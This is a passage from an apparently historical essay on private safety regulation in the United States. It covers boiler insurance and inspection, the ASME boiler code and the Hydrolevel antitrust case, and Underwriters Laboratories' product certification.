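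Owners had other reasons to pay for inspection. It could prevent a long stoppage or a death, losses that the insurer's claims did not fully reflect. The company also analysed customers' boiler water in its own laboratory and drew up plans for new boilers at little or no charge.

### Fitch's formula

In its early days the company usually charged 1 to 1.5 per cent of the amount insured each year, and more for higher pressures. Insuring two boilers for a total of $4,000 cost $40 a year at 80 pounds per square inch. This pricing became unfair as factories replaced several small boilers with one large one. If the cover was a fixed sum per boiler, replacing three boilers with one cut the premium by two-thirds, although Fitch thought the hazard had probably increased.

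He considered the following formula possibly the best method yet devised:

*premium = 25N + L + 2M + 0.10MN*

*N* is the number of boilers and *M* is the cover in thousands of dollars. *L* is a district charge, because inspectors in the South and West had to travel further between boilers. The first two terms pay for inspection and overheads. The $25 per boiler includes commission and administration as well as inspection. The last two terms are for losses only, at $2 for each thousand dollars of cover, plus another ten cents per thousand for each boiler, since more boilers meant somewhat more risk.

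For two boilers with $10,000 of cover, the premium is $72 + *L*, of which $50 + *L* pays for inspection and overheads and $22 is the charge for losses. With $50,000 of cover, inspection and overheads still cost $50 + *L*, but the charge for losses rises to $110, bringing the premium to $160 + *L*.

The insurer therefore has five times as much to lose in the second case, and a much stronger reason to look for corrosion, but the formula includes no more money for inspection. Leaving *L* aside, losses account for 31 per cent of the first premium and 69 per cent of the second. Insurers actually paid out far less than that, according to both Risteen's and Smith's figures. Including *L* would narrow the difference, and some of the rest may have been a margin for disasters.

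### The loss nobody could price

Tail risk is the risk of a very unlikely loss so large that it dominates the expected harm. Boiler insurers faced at least a mild version of it. Fitch thought the danger of a catastrophe was much smaller than in fire insurance, but boiler insurers also had far less premium income to cover one. In 1894, 36 boilers exploded together at Shamokin, Pennsylvania. In 1909, three boilers exploded in Milwaukee and did about $125,000 of damage.

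Until shortly before Fitch wrote, insurers considered roughly $5,000 of cover per boiler enough. By his time a single policy might cover several hundred thousand dollars, and insurers were reinsuring more of the excess with other companies. Fitch approved of the larger policies but warned that one disaster might cause larger losses than insurers had ever seen. He thought it "impossible to gauge" when a catastrophe would come or what it would cost, and compared the attempt to predicting earthquakes from past ones.

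Fitch's formula nevertheless included a ten-cent charge that was partly a provision for catastrophe. On two boilers with $50,000 of cover, the charge came to $10. Beyond that, Fitch relied on the best possible inspections. Insurers could inspect well because they understood how boilers failed, even though they could not estimate how often the worst failures would happen.

Inspection had limits too. A boiler in Rochester exploded with an inspector in the room. American Machinist reported that the boiler was only four years old and that the inspector, Patrick Shields, was among the dead.

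### Were insured boilers safer?

A direct comparison of insured and uninsured boilers is hard to find. The company was well placed to make one, since it knew which boilers it insured and collected reports of explosions across the country. But its magazine's list for November 1889 describes 18 explosions, including one late report from October, without identifying which boilers the company insured. Smith gives an accident rate of 2.8 a year per thousand insured high-pressure fire-tube boilers, but no rate for uninsured ones. His "accidents" also include ruptures too small to be called explosions.

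National totals give the company's case little support. The company counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people, as Scientific American reported in *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. It counted 161 in the first eleven months of 1889. From October 1867 to the end of 1908 it recorded 10,051 explosions, or about 244 a year, and 10,884 deaths in the United States and nearby parts of Canada and Mexico. Explosions must therefore have been considerably more frequent after 1889. The risk per boiler could still have fallen, because the number of boilers was rising and the company may have learned of more of the explosions.

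Even if explosions did become rarer, inspectors would not deserve all the credit. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates that boiler explosions on steamboats on America's western rivers fell from about 80 per billion person-miles in 1825 to 6 in 1851, before the first effective federal regulation and long before Hartford Steam Boiler sold a policy. Boat builders had gradually improved the machinery, and a new kind of pump kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat stood at the dock. The paper finds that the federal law of 1852 sharply reduced explosions at first, but they were already declining.

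A simple comparison could also mislead because the uninsured boilers were of different kinds. Locomotive boilers were mostly uninsured and exploded often. Fitch noticed that they had exploded less often in the previous year or two, and he credited new federal rules on their design and inspection. Woodworking mills had 47 of the 170 explosions in 1880, more than any other class, and Fitch blamed poor care for at least part of the high accident rate at sawmills.

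The company's refusal to insure bad boilers would by itself have created a gap in explosion rates between insured and uninsured boilers. Suppose a country has 9,500 sound boilers, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of exploding in a year, and 500 badly corroded ones, each with a 1 in 50 chance. An insurer examines some of them, accepts 5,000 sound ones and does nothing more. The expected number of explosions a year is one among the insured boilers and about 11 among the other 5,000. The insured boilers look eleven times safer, although the insurer has prevented no explosions.

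If owners responded to refusals by replacing all 500 corroded boilers with sound ones, the country would have two explosions a year instead of 12. In 1869 the company reported that the owners of the four boilers it had condemned were replacing them. Risteen wrote forty years later that owners who really needed a new boiler were seldom hard to convince. Both accounts come from the company, however, and some owners in Britain had kept using rejected boilers.

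Careful owners were probably more likely to buy insurance, which would explain part of any gap between insured and uninsured boilers, but even they cannot have known about every danger. The February 1869 inspections found 26 dangerous defects in 332 boilers whose owners were customers or applicants. By the start of 1909 the company had condemned 19,700 boilers, and Risteen claimed that in most cases the owner had no idea of the danger. If that is even roughly true, inspection alerted careful owners to dangers they could not otherwise have acted on.

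The number of explosions that inspection prevented depends on how soon the condemned boilers would have burst. If each had a one in 50 chance of bursting within a year, replacing the 572 boilers that the company condemned in 1908 would have prevented about 11 explosions in the following year, or nearly 5 per cent of the annual average. Repairing the 15,878 dangerous defects that inspectors found in 1908 would have prevented more, but there is no way to tell how many of those boilers were close to bursting.

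## The American boiler code and the Hydrolevel case

Hartford Steam Boiler could refuse to insure a boiler that looked dangerous, but some dangerous boilers had no visible defects. Shortly before eight in the morning on 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and brought down the part of the building where about 200 people were working. Fire spread through the wreckage before rescuers could reach many of them. Fifty-eight people died and another 117 were injured.

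The boiler had been insured and inspected since it was new in 1891. According to *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), an article in Hartford's own magazine, *The Locomotive*, the company's inspector examined the boiler on 28 December 1904, found no defects and pronounced it perfectly safe. The factory apparently did not light it again until the day before the explosion.

Rivets joined the overlapping edges of the boiler's shell plates in a lap joint. Hartford concluded that a crack had started where the two plates touched and had spread through the metal. An inspector could not see such a crack from either side until it broke through, and it might not leak before then.

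Hartford had an interest in calling the crack undetectable, and other explanations circulated. The City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) still blames an "over-worked" boiler. The engineer's wife said he had been running the boiler at a pressure it could not take, and a factory official told reporters that the engineer took his orders on pressure from Hartford. But an assistant had seen a safe reading on the gauge minutes before the explosion. At the inquest, two state inspectors and three from insurance companies agreed that no known test would have found the crack. The district attorney charged nobody, but he thought the person morally responsible was "the man who devised this particular type of boiler".

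Insurers already knew about these cracks. The Rochester boiler that killed a Hartford inspector had burst because of a hidden fracture, though *American Machinist* called the boiler well made. *1905 Lap Joint Boiler Explosion* (2010), an online extract from Hartford's magazine for January 1905, describes another boiler with an old fracture about five feet long.

Thousands of boilers with lap joints were in use, and if Hartford had refused to insure them, a competitor would probably have taken the business. A construction rule that bound every manufacturer would have avoided that problem. It would also have been easy to enforce, since an inspector can see what kind of joint a boiler has even when he cannot see a crack inside the joint.

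### From state rules to a national code

In December 1906 a boiler exploded at another Massachusetts shoe factory, in Lynn. The state's new governor demanded action in his inaugural address, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' (ASME) history of its standards. ASME, a professional body founded in 1880, helped to overcome manufacturers' objections to state interference. The legislature passed a boiler law in 1907, followed by *An Act Relative To The Operation And Inspection Of Steam Boilers* (1908). A five-man Board of Boiler Rules published the state's requirements in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. A bill in the Massachusetts House of Representatives, *An Act To Require Boiler Insurance Companies To Make A Detailed Return* (1907), proposed that insurers report their inspections of every insured boiler to the chief of the District Police.

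State inspectors could miss problems too. In 1910 one approved a second-hand locomotive boiler at an ice company in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, for 70 pounds per square inch. The boiler exploded that December because of a faulty pressure gauge, killing 17 people.

Ohio drafted its own boiler law in 1911, so manufacturers faced the prospect of different rules in every state. That year ASME's president, Edward Meier, proposed a committee to write a uniform code. According to ASME, Meier was also president of a boiler company and an active member of the manufacturers' association. The committee's chairman, the consulting engineer John Stevens, had served on the Massachusetts board.

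In 1915 ASME published the first edition of its boiler code, a 114-page book dated 1914. The code barred lengthwise lap joints in boiler shells more than 36 inches across, a limit that the Brockton boiler, at 72 inches, would have exceeded.

Some manufacturers opposed the limits on steam pressure, and several railway managers wanted separate inspection rules for their boilers. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes how John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, angrily accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. Sixty years later another manufacturer, Hydrolevel, took a similar complaint to court and won.

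### Who wrote, adopted and enforced the rules

ASME's code had legal force only where states and cities wrote it into law. California's Industrial Accident Commission reprinted the whole code in a draft of its boiler safety orders. *Duties of Board of Boiler Rules* (2021), in the Massachusetts General Laws, allows the state's board to write its own rules or adopt those of "a recognized engineering organization". The board adopted the 2019 edition of ASME's code in *Power Boilers*.

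Even after a state adopted the code, other states did not have to accept the boilers it approved. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps. State and city chief inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors in 1919 to deal with this problem. The National Board is a private association, although its members are public officials. It examines inspectors, registers boilers and authorises its own stamp, which makes it easier to move a boiler from one state to another.

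Insurers provide much of the enforcement. A National Board Bulletin explains the term "authorized inspection agencies" as "insurance companies". In Massachusetts, owners must report their boilers to the state every year unless an insurer guarantees regular inspections, under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Reports as to boilers not inspected by insurers*. Until May 2012, insurers there also issued the certificate that allowed a boiler to operate. According to the insurance agency DeLand Gibson, insurers have since sent their findings to the state, which issues the certificate for $50. Under a bill before the New Jersey Legislature in 1967, insurers would collect the state's inspection fee from the owner.

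Engineers wrote the code, states gave it legal force, and insurers' employees checked the boilers. If a boiler exploded after passing inspection, its insurer lost money, but the engineers who wrote the code did not.

Manufacturers and insurers also sat on the official bodies that made or adopted the rules. The Los Angeles committee on California's orders had members from Hartford, a rival insurer, a boiler works and two labour organisations. *The Department of Labor and Industry*, an account of Pennsylvania's labour department, describes a boiler board of manufacturers, insurers and two city inspectors, who represented both boiler owners and the public. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Board of boiler rules* reserves one seat each for manufacturers, insurers, users and an operating engineer, alongside a state official. The Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *Meeting of March 6, 2025* (2025)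 records that all five members attended. States had few other sources of boiler expertise, but these experts often worked for companies that the rules could help or hurt.

### Access to the stamp

A manufacturer that met ASME's requirements received a die for stamping the society's symbol on each boiler that passed inspection. Officials and buyers could recognise a compliant boiler by this stamp. Many large industrial buyers insisted on it, so a manufacturer without it could struggle to sell even a good boiler.

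In its *Complaint* (1970), the U.S. Department of Justice accused ASME and the National Board of shutting out foreign competitors in this way. The department alleged that since at least 1949 both bodies had refused their stamps to every manufacturer outside the United States and Canada, though many could meet the technical standard. By 1970, forty-two states had adopted the code's rules for power boilers. American sales of boilers and pressure vessels exceeded $1 billion in 1967, and imports made up only a small percentage of sales.

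The department also pointed out that seven of the nine men on the executive committee that led ASME's boiler work in 1969 were officers or employees of American boiler manufacturers, their suppliers, or insurers that did business with them.

The two bodies accepted the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Final Judgment* (1972) without a trial and without admitting anything, so no court tested these allegations. The judge ordered them to offer foreign manufacturers the stamps and registration on the same terms as domestic ones, and to open the National Board's inspector qualification to foreigners. They had to inspect foreign factories to the same standard, charge the same rates for inspection time, and give written reasons for rejecting any foreign applicant. The judge neither approved nor disapproved of the technical rules. According to Invention & Technology, the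 code became a de facto international standard the same year.

### A letter about fuel cutoffs

While that suit was pending, an American manufacturer used ASME's name against an American rival. The case concerned the low-water fuel cutoff, which stops a heating boiler's burner before the water runs low enough for the boiler to overheat or explode. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), McDonnell & Miller had dominated this market for decades. Its device used a floating bulb that tripped a switch as the water level fell.

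Hydrolevel entered the market in the mid-1960s with a fixed probe in the side of the boiler. Boiling water surges, so the surface repeatedly dipped below the probe for a moment even when there was plenty of water. Hydrolevel therefore added a short delay before the fuel shut off. In early 1971 the Brooklyn Union Gas Company, which had bought McDonnell & Miller's cutoffs for several years, decided to switch to Hydrolevel's.

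John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted the rules for heating boilers. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive vice president of Hartford Steam Boiler. Texas A&M University's *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, a case study for engineering students, says that Eugene Mitchell, McDonnell & Miller's head of sales, had the idea of asking ASME for a ruling. In early April Mitchell and James took Hardin to dinner at the Drake Hotel in Chicago, and Hardin agreed with their reading of the code.

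James drafted an inquiry, Hardin suggested changes, and the letter went to ASME under Mitchell's name on 12 April. It asked whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and did not mention Hydrolevel. ASME's secretary for boiler matters, W. Bradford Hoyt, followed the normal routine and passed it to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, who then answered a question he had helped to write. Hardin treated his answer as an "unofficial communication", which let him avoid putting it to the rest of the subcommittee. Hoyt signed the reply without checking its accuracy and sent it on ASME stationery on 29 April.

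The code required the cutoff to stop the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, the tube that shows the water level. Hardin wrote that the device had to act "immediately and positively" at that point, and that with a delay there was no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The appeals court later pointed out that this reasoning was flawed, because mounting the probe higher can compensate for the delay. If the water can fall half an inch during the delay, a probe mounted an inch above the bottom of the glass will still stop the fuel in time.

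McDonnell & Miller told its salesmen to say that Hydrolevel's product failed the ASME code. Hydrolevel found out months later from a former customer who had a copy of the letter, and in March 1972 it demanded a correction. James had by then succeeded Hardin as chairman. Texas A&M says he stayed out of the subcommittee's discussion, but he reported its recommendation to the main committee and suggested a warning paragraph for the reply. In that reply, dated 9 June, ASME confirmed the "intent" of the earlier letter but also said that the code did not prohibit time delays. Four days later, the agreed judgment in the government's antitrust suit was submitted to the court.

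Customers remained wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* described Hydrolevel's difficulties in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared everyone involved. It commended James for his "forthright manner", without discovering that he had helped to write the inquiry. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months, and before the trial it sold for salvage value everything it owned except the lawsuit.

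Hartford's position complicates the idea that an insurer can be trusted to judge because it pays for accidents. Hartford had good reason to want reliable cutoffs, and Hardin may have believed what he wrote. But the conglomerate ITT owned a controlling interest in Hartford and, within the year, also bought McDonnell & Miller. Even without that connection, having to pay for boiler losses gave Hartford no particular reason to treat a competitor of McDonnell & Miller fairly.

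A single misleading letter would not meet Carpenter and Moss's stricter test for capture, but there is further evidence. In November 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on because of his "skill in influencing the various code making bodies". The executive called this a planned strategy and linked it to the company's market share of more than 70 per cent.

### Why the Court held ASME liable

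Hartford settled for $75,000 and McDonnell & Miller for $725,000, leaving ASME to face trial alone. The jury found ASME liable in 1979 and put Hydrolevel's losses at $3.3 million. The judge subtracted the settlements and tripled the remainder, as antitrust law requires, for a total award of $7.5 million.

ASME argued that it had gained nothing from the scheme and should not be liable for volunteers who were serving their employers. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, six to three. Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion relied on apparent authority, a doctrine under which an organisation is liable for people who seem to outsiders to be speaking for it, even if they are acting for themselves. Customers had believed Hardin's letter because it came from ASME. Forty-six states had adopted the boiler code, and a single unofficial reply had seriously harmed a competitor.

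Blackmun also considered which rule would make such abuse less likely. If ASME were liable only for acts it had approved, it would do best to know as little as possible about its committees' work. A rule that applied only when agents meant to benefit ASME would not cover people who abused their position for an employer. Only ASME could supervise all its committees, so he wanted it to have a reason to do so. He left one protection for standard-setters, noting that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support on safety grounds.

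Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed with the result but thought the Court did not need a broad new rule. The jury, following instructions that ASME had accepted, had already found that the society ratified or adopted its members' actions.

Justice Lewis Powell, joined by two colleagues, dissented. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and one fraudulent answer had exposed it to damages that would destroy many such organisations. The company that benefited had paid less than a tenth as much. Powell thought ASME was as much a victim as Hydrolevel. He argued that it relied on volunteers whom a small staff could hardly control, and that no procedure would stop a determined fraud. He also argued that ASME might stop answering questions about its code, which would not make boilers safer.

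Powell was right that the damages fell on the wrong party in the wrong proportions. His argument about procedures is weaker, because the fraud was simple. It worked because one man was allowed to answer an inquiry privately and nobody asked who had written it. ASME also had chances to put matters right in 1972 and 1974, but in 1974 it praised James.

A second jury put Hydrolevel's losses at $1.1 million, a third of the first jury's figure, and tripling brought the award to $3.3 million. Lawyers' fees were also in dispute, and the case settled for $4.75 million.

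McDonnell & Miller benefited from an overly strict reading of a sensible rule, that a boiler must shut off its fuel before the water runs low. ASME's committee eventually read the rule in a way that allowed Hydrolevel's device. Other kinds of capture let unsafe products through. A strict reading is harder to recognise as an abuse than a lenient one, because an engineer who insists on it appears to be putting safety first.

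ASME continued to answer inquiries, but under stricter rules. Texas A&M reports that at least five people now had to review each interpretation, up from two, and that staff and committee members had to sign a pledge to follow rules on conflicts of interest. Anyone who thought an interpretation unfair could appeal, and every committee had to review its own work every two years. ASME also began to publish its answers, which it had previously shared only with the inquirer and the committee concerned. In doing so, it found technical errors in a few of them and issued corrections. If ASME had published Hardin's letter in 1971, Hydrolevel could have challenged it within weeks instead of learning about it from a former customer.

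## Underwriters Laboratories and the testing of electrical goods

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American organisation whose circled initials appear on lamps, plugs and toasters, both writes safety standards and tests products against them, whereas ASME wrote a boiler code and left inspectors employed by others to apply it. Cheit (1990) calls this combination UL's most important feature in *Setting Safety Standards*, a comparison of government and private safety rules in the United States.

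An inspector could examine the inside of every insured boiler once a year, but nobody could inspect every light socket, because factories made them in huge numbers and electricians installed them inside walls. UL therefore had to judge a design from a few samples and then find a way to ensure that the factory kept making the same product.

### A laboratory above a fire station

American cities already had good reason to fear fire when electric light arrived. Chicago lost more than 17,500 buildings in 1871, and Boston lost 776 the next year. The historian Scott Knowles writes in *The Disaster Experts* (2011) that fire carried "the grave possibility of exterminating entire cities". *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), reprints parts of Knowles's book and is the most detailed account of UL's early years, though UL published it to celebrate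 itself.

In 1892 fire insurers considered refusing to cover the upcoming World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago. The builders had run miles of electrical wiring close to walls of plaster and jute. The insurers brought in William Merrill, a young engineer who inspected wiring for Boston's fire insurers and had failed to persuade them to set up a testing laboratory. He made rounds with the fire patrols, and the insurers issued the policies partly because of his inspections.

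Merrill stayed in Chicago and opened his laboratory on the third floor of a fire patrol station, in a room that also served as the hayloft. He had two employees and $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, and two regional organisations of fire insurers gave modest support. According to UL's authorised history, he was also backed from the beginning by some manufacturers of electrical equipment, whose products he would test.

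In 1895 the laboratory carried out 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test. A single insurer would often have had no reason to pay for a test alone. Suppose a faulty socket would cause $2,000 of fire damage a year, spread evenly over 100 insurers. Each insurer would save only $20 if the socket stayed off the market, less than the $40 test, but together they would save fifty times the test's cost. Insurers solved this problem by sharing a laboratory, and because they paid for the fires, they wanted the laboratory to find faults.

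Merrill signed his first report on 24 March 1894. It covered an asbestos paper that a manufacturer had submitted and described as fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill found that the paper would not burn but did absorb water, so he concluded that it could not be considered an insulating material.

The report was correct on both points, and it shows how much a certification depends on which questions the certifier asks. UL and other fire specialists helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. UL's history acknowledges that asbestos later proved deadly when inhaled, but maintains that it saved many lives from fire. Fire insurers had funded the laboratory to study fire, and none of its backers would have had to pay for lung disease.

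### From sample to label

UL's first published standard, in 1903, covered tin-clad fire doors. A manufacturer who wanted a listing filed a description of the product and supplied as many samples as UL asked for. Testing took from ten days to six months, and the average in 1916 was a month. UL's engineers burned roofing in artificial gales and heated safes before dropping them.

About half the products UL tested passed. The manufacturer paid either way, which removed the most obvious incentive to pass a bad product. UL also prided itself on not consulting for manufacturers whose products had failed, though they could read the standard, make changes and pay for another test. The failure rate shows that UL was willing to reject products, but some of those products must have passed later after minor changes.

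Merrill had others review his own engineers' findings. In his introduction to Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923), a book to which UL held the copyright, he wrote that from the beginning the laboratory gave no opinion until competent field engineers in separate territories had reviewed it. This review grew into a system of councils, made up largely of prominent insurance men, that could approve or reject the laboratory's findings. Knowles considers the councils a significant step in the history of American risk prevention.

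In 1898 the laboratory began to publish lists of the electrical fittings it had approved. An insurer could learn from a list that a model had once passed, but the factory could switch to cheaper parts the following month. The danger was obvious with fire extinguishers, which might hang on a wall for years before anybody used them. At the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago, where 602 people died in a fire in 1903, the extinguishers were tubes containing about ten cents' worth of baking soda.

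UL issued its first extinguisher label in 1905 and started regular inspections at the manufacturer's plant, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc.*, by Ellen Wernick. UL set up a general label service in 1906. Between 1915 and 1923, the number of labels it issued rose from fifty million a year to fifty million a month.

The factory visits still work in much the same way. *Underwriters Laboratories Incorporated*, a 1995 document from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), describes them. UL's representatives came unannounced at least four times a year. They examined or tested products on the spot and could send samples, including ones bought on the open market, to a UL laboratory. UL could forbid a new manufacturer to ship labelled goods until an inspector had passed the first production run. It also controlled who printed the labels and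 how many. Its main sanction was to make a manufacturer remove the marks from products that did not comply.

Four visits a year are much better at stopping a manufacturer from deliberately cheapening a design than at catching occasional bad workmanship. Suppose one in every hundred toasters from a factory has a loose wire, and the inspector tests ten on each visit. The chance of finding at least one faulty toaster in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. But if the factory has put an inferior switch in every toaster, the inspector will find it in the first one opened.

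The number of products also limits what the visits can do. In 2005 more than 71,000 manufacturers were making UL-certified products, and UL's marks were on 19 billion products, according to Rauchwerger and Errera (2006), in *Underwriters Laboratories*. If the 19 billion figure covers a single year, as a similar UL count from 1998 did, four visits to each manufacturer would mean about one visit per 67,000 labelled products. The factory therefore has to do most of the checking, and the inspector's main role is to make sure it does so honestly.

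The label also indicates little about what happens after the sale. Cheit found private standard-setters reluctant to address misuse by consumers, seemingly because they feared lawsuits. Boiler inspectors also faced the problem of misuse, when stokers operated boilers carelessly.

### A voluntary label that was hard to refuse

No general law required manufacturers to apply to UL, and at first some did well without its approval. Electric irons came on the market in 1912 and sold in large numbers, although early models often started fires. Wernick says that UL did not list a flat iron until 1926, when it passed one with an automatic temperature control. UL had refused to list a popular product for fourteen years, which suggests that it was independent. But millions of householders seem not to have cared whether an iron had a UL label.

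The label mattered more to people responsible for fire losses. UL's 1901 charter allowed it to contract with manufacturers about recommending their products to insurers, who used its favourable reports to judge the buildings they covered. UL also briefly certified aeroplanes in the early 1920s, when owners needed its certificate to get insurance.

City inspectors also came to rely on the label. A building inspector with no laboratory to test whether a fuse box was safe could easily see whether it had a label. The National Fire Protection Association, where Merrill was secretary-treasurer for five years and later president, is a membership body that writes the National Electrical Code. It built UL's test results into its codes, and states and cities gave such codes the force of law. Cheit notes that municipal building codes frequently incorporated UL's standards directly.

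This arrangement leaves it unclear who is responsible for approving a product. In 1913, UL replaced the word "approved" with "Listed and Inspected". It still objects when a company advertises a product as "UL approved", because only a government agency, which the trade calls the "authority having jurisdiction", can approve or reject a product. But the agency often requires a test by UL or another laboratory before it decides. If the product later starts a fire, the laboratory can say that it never approved the product, and the agency can say that it relied on the laboratory's test.

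Large retailers added commercial pressure. The department store chain J. C. Penney wrote private safety standards into its purchase orders. Cheit reports that by 1990 people familiar with the system commonly said it was impossible to sell an electrical appliance in the United States without a UL listing. That was an exaggeration, but being free to sell elsewhere was worth little to a manufacturer shut out of the big chains.

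Federal rules came late, with the founding of OSHA in 1970. The agency adopted private standards wholesale and looked foolish enforcing rules on toilet seats and stepladders. It also named UL and Factory Mutual, which was run by a group of mutual insurers, as acceptable testers of certain workplace equipment. In 1988 it set up a system of "nationally recognized testing laboratories" and gave both temporary recognition for five years. Employers had to use equipment certified by a recognised laboratory wherever OSHA's rules called for certification.

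To keep OSHA's recognition, UL had to show that it was independent of manufacturers, had proper equipment and staff, inspected factories, and handled complaints fairly. OSHA sent reviewers to UL's laboratories in the United States and Asia before renewing the recognition in 1995. The agency invited public comment on the renewal and received one response, from UL, which wanted a fuller list of the standards it could test to.

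The courts gave manufacturers another reason to want the mark. Rauchwerger and Errera, two Chicago lawyers, explain that judges have admitted compliance with UL's standards as evidence that a product was "state of the art". The mark is not conclusive proof that the product was safe, so a manufacturer with the mark can still lose the case.

These private standards lacked the force of law, but they covered much more than the government's. UL had more than 500 published standards in effect in the 1980s. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency responsible for household goods, had 21 in 1984, many inherited from older laws.

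### Who paid, and who could say no

The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the fire insurers' national association, was the laboratory's main sponsor from 1901 and paid for the laboratory's headquarters, a fireproof building in Chicago. George Babb, the board's president, told its annual meeting in 1912 that the laboratory's work was growing "in volume and usefulness", as quoted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (2011). The laboratory was described as "established and maintained by" the board in the title of a 1915 UL pamphlet, listed in the Online Books Page's *Underwriters' Laboratories*, a library catalogue.

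Soon afterwards the insurers stopped supporting UL directly, and manufacturers' fees paid for the work. Wernick dates the change to 1916, and UL's own history dates it to 1917. It was probably less abrupt than either date suggests. Merrill complained to a board official, C. F. Shallcross, about press notices claiming that the insurers contributed large sums each year to the laboratory's running costs, and wrote that the published accounts would not support the claim. If he was right, manufacturers were already paying for much of the work before the formal break.

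Merrill wanted to be free of what outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda. Shallcross wanted to save the National Board from "being made a party to suits and controversies", because rejected manufacturers had begun to sue. He mentioned disputes over wire, hose and acetylene equipment. The risk of being sued gave the fire insurers a reason to move further away from the laboratory they had created. In the Hydrolevel case sixty years later, by contrast, the Supreme Court held ASME liable for its committees so that it would supervise them more closely.

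UL adopted client-paid certification after the break, but insurers kept a great deal of control. Alphonso Dugan, the western manager of the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, joined UL's board in 1909 and chaired it from 1921 to 1938. The councils that reviewed test results ranged from 8 members for burglary protection to 48 for electricity.

Manufacturers paid for UL's tests but could not overrule the results. Many of the people with that power worked for companies that lost money when a bad product started a fire. UL sold no insurance, so unlike Hartford Steam Boiler it did not pay for losses when something it had certified failed, but its reviewers had a similar reason to be careful. A manufacturer who disliked a result had few alternatives, because another laboratory's certificate was worth little unless insurers accepted it.

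The weakness of this arrangement was that insurers had little to lose from refusing a safe product. Although UL says that council members had no personal or business conflicts of interest, an insurer on the electrical council would pay part of the cost if the council approved a dangerous fuse, but none of the cost of keeping a useful one off the market.

UL's non-profit status was another supposed safeguard. The laboratory reincorporated as a non-profit company in 1936, but it lost a tax case in 1943 when a federal court decided that testing for public safety was a business rather than a charity. The Internal Revenue Service accepted its non-profit status in 1954. A non-profit laboratory has no shareholders to pay, but it still needs fees to pay its engineers. By 1997 UL was taking in $351.5 million a year.

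Cheit thinks that critics of private standard-setters rely too much on the theory of capture. The common argument that such bodies adopt weak rules because members who dislike strict ones can leave does not apply to UL, which has no members and whose own engineers wrote its standards. Cheit suggests several reasons why private rules may be stricter than expected, including engineers' professional pride, fear of lawsuits and a wish to keep the government from stepping in. But he also found that private committees lacked genuine representatives of consumers. In 2000 UL announced that panels of consumer groups, manufacturers and regulators would begin voting on its standards.

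There is little evidence that the label reduced fires. UL's history credits it with preventing "untold thousands of injuries and deaths", but gives no estimate and does not compare labelled with unlabelled goods. National fire losses were high, but they do not show that UL failed, because wooden buildings, rising prices and careless smokers had more to do with them than faulty sockets. In 1916 the Bureau of Standards, the federal government's measurement laboratory, put the annual loss at over $300 million, nearly ten times as much per head as in the leading European countries. Alvah Small, a vice president of UL, said that the country had burned almost $500 million of property in 1921.

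UL's research probably also helped where no label was involved, much as Fairbairn's experiments on boiler tubes had. In 1916 UL was preparing to test about 90 steel columns and a few concrete ones with the Bureau and a laboratory run by mutual insurers. The engineers would load each column while heating it in a gas furnace, to learn how much fireproofing it needed. At the time, some city codes evidently required too much fireproofing and others too little. The results, published in 1919, gave builders a common way to rate how long a structure would withstand a fire. UL Research Institutes says that fire tests still use the same temperature curve.

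### The refillable fuse

A fuse contains a strip of metal that melts and cuts off the electricity when the current gets too high. In an ordinary cartridge fuse, the strip is sealed inside a tube, and the owner throws the whole fuse away once it has blown. The Economy Fuse and Manufacturing Company sold a fuse with a replaceable strip. UL refused to approve it, and the company contested the refusal.

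There were plausible safety arguments against the design. Someone might put in a strip that was too thick, and the wires in the wall would then overheat before the fuse blew. A tube that had been through one short circuit might burst in the next. But every refilled fuse was a lost sale for a manufacturer of disposable ones, whose products already had UL's approval. As with Hydrolevel's fuel cutoff, a strict decision could protect the public, established companies, or both.

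The dispute went to the Bureau of Standards, which appointed five referees. *Investigation of cartridge-inclosed fuses* (Rosa, Brooks and colleagues, 1916) compared the fire and accident hazard of the Economy fuse with that of approved fuses.

The referees were right to compare the refillable fuse with the fuses UL already accepted. It might be dangerous in some conditions, but UL could fairly exclude it only if it was worse than those fuses. Testing both also checked UL's earlier decisions. Economy was in a much stronger position than Hydrolevel was in 1972, when Hydrolevel had only a copy of a letter and had to ask ASME itself for a correction.

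The Bureau was planning the column tests with UL in the same year, but it did not depend on fees from fuse manufacturers or on insurance premiums. By 1995 UL had a more ordinary complaints procedure, under which a dissatisfied client could appeal to the engineer's supervisor and eventually to UL's president. OSHA considered this acceptable, although nobody outside UL would have repeated the tests.

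### Circuit breakers that might not trip

Economy complained that UL had been too strict, but with Federal Pacific Electric the problem was that UL had not been strict enough. The company was a large manufacturer of circuit breakers, the switches in a household panel that cut the power when a circuit carries too much current. Its Stab-Lok breakers, which carried UL's label, went into millions of American homes.

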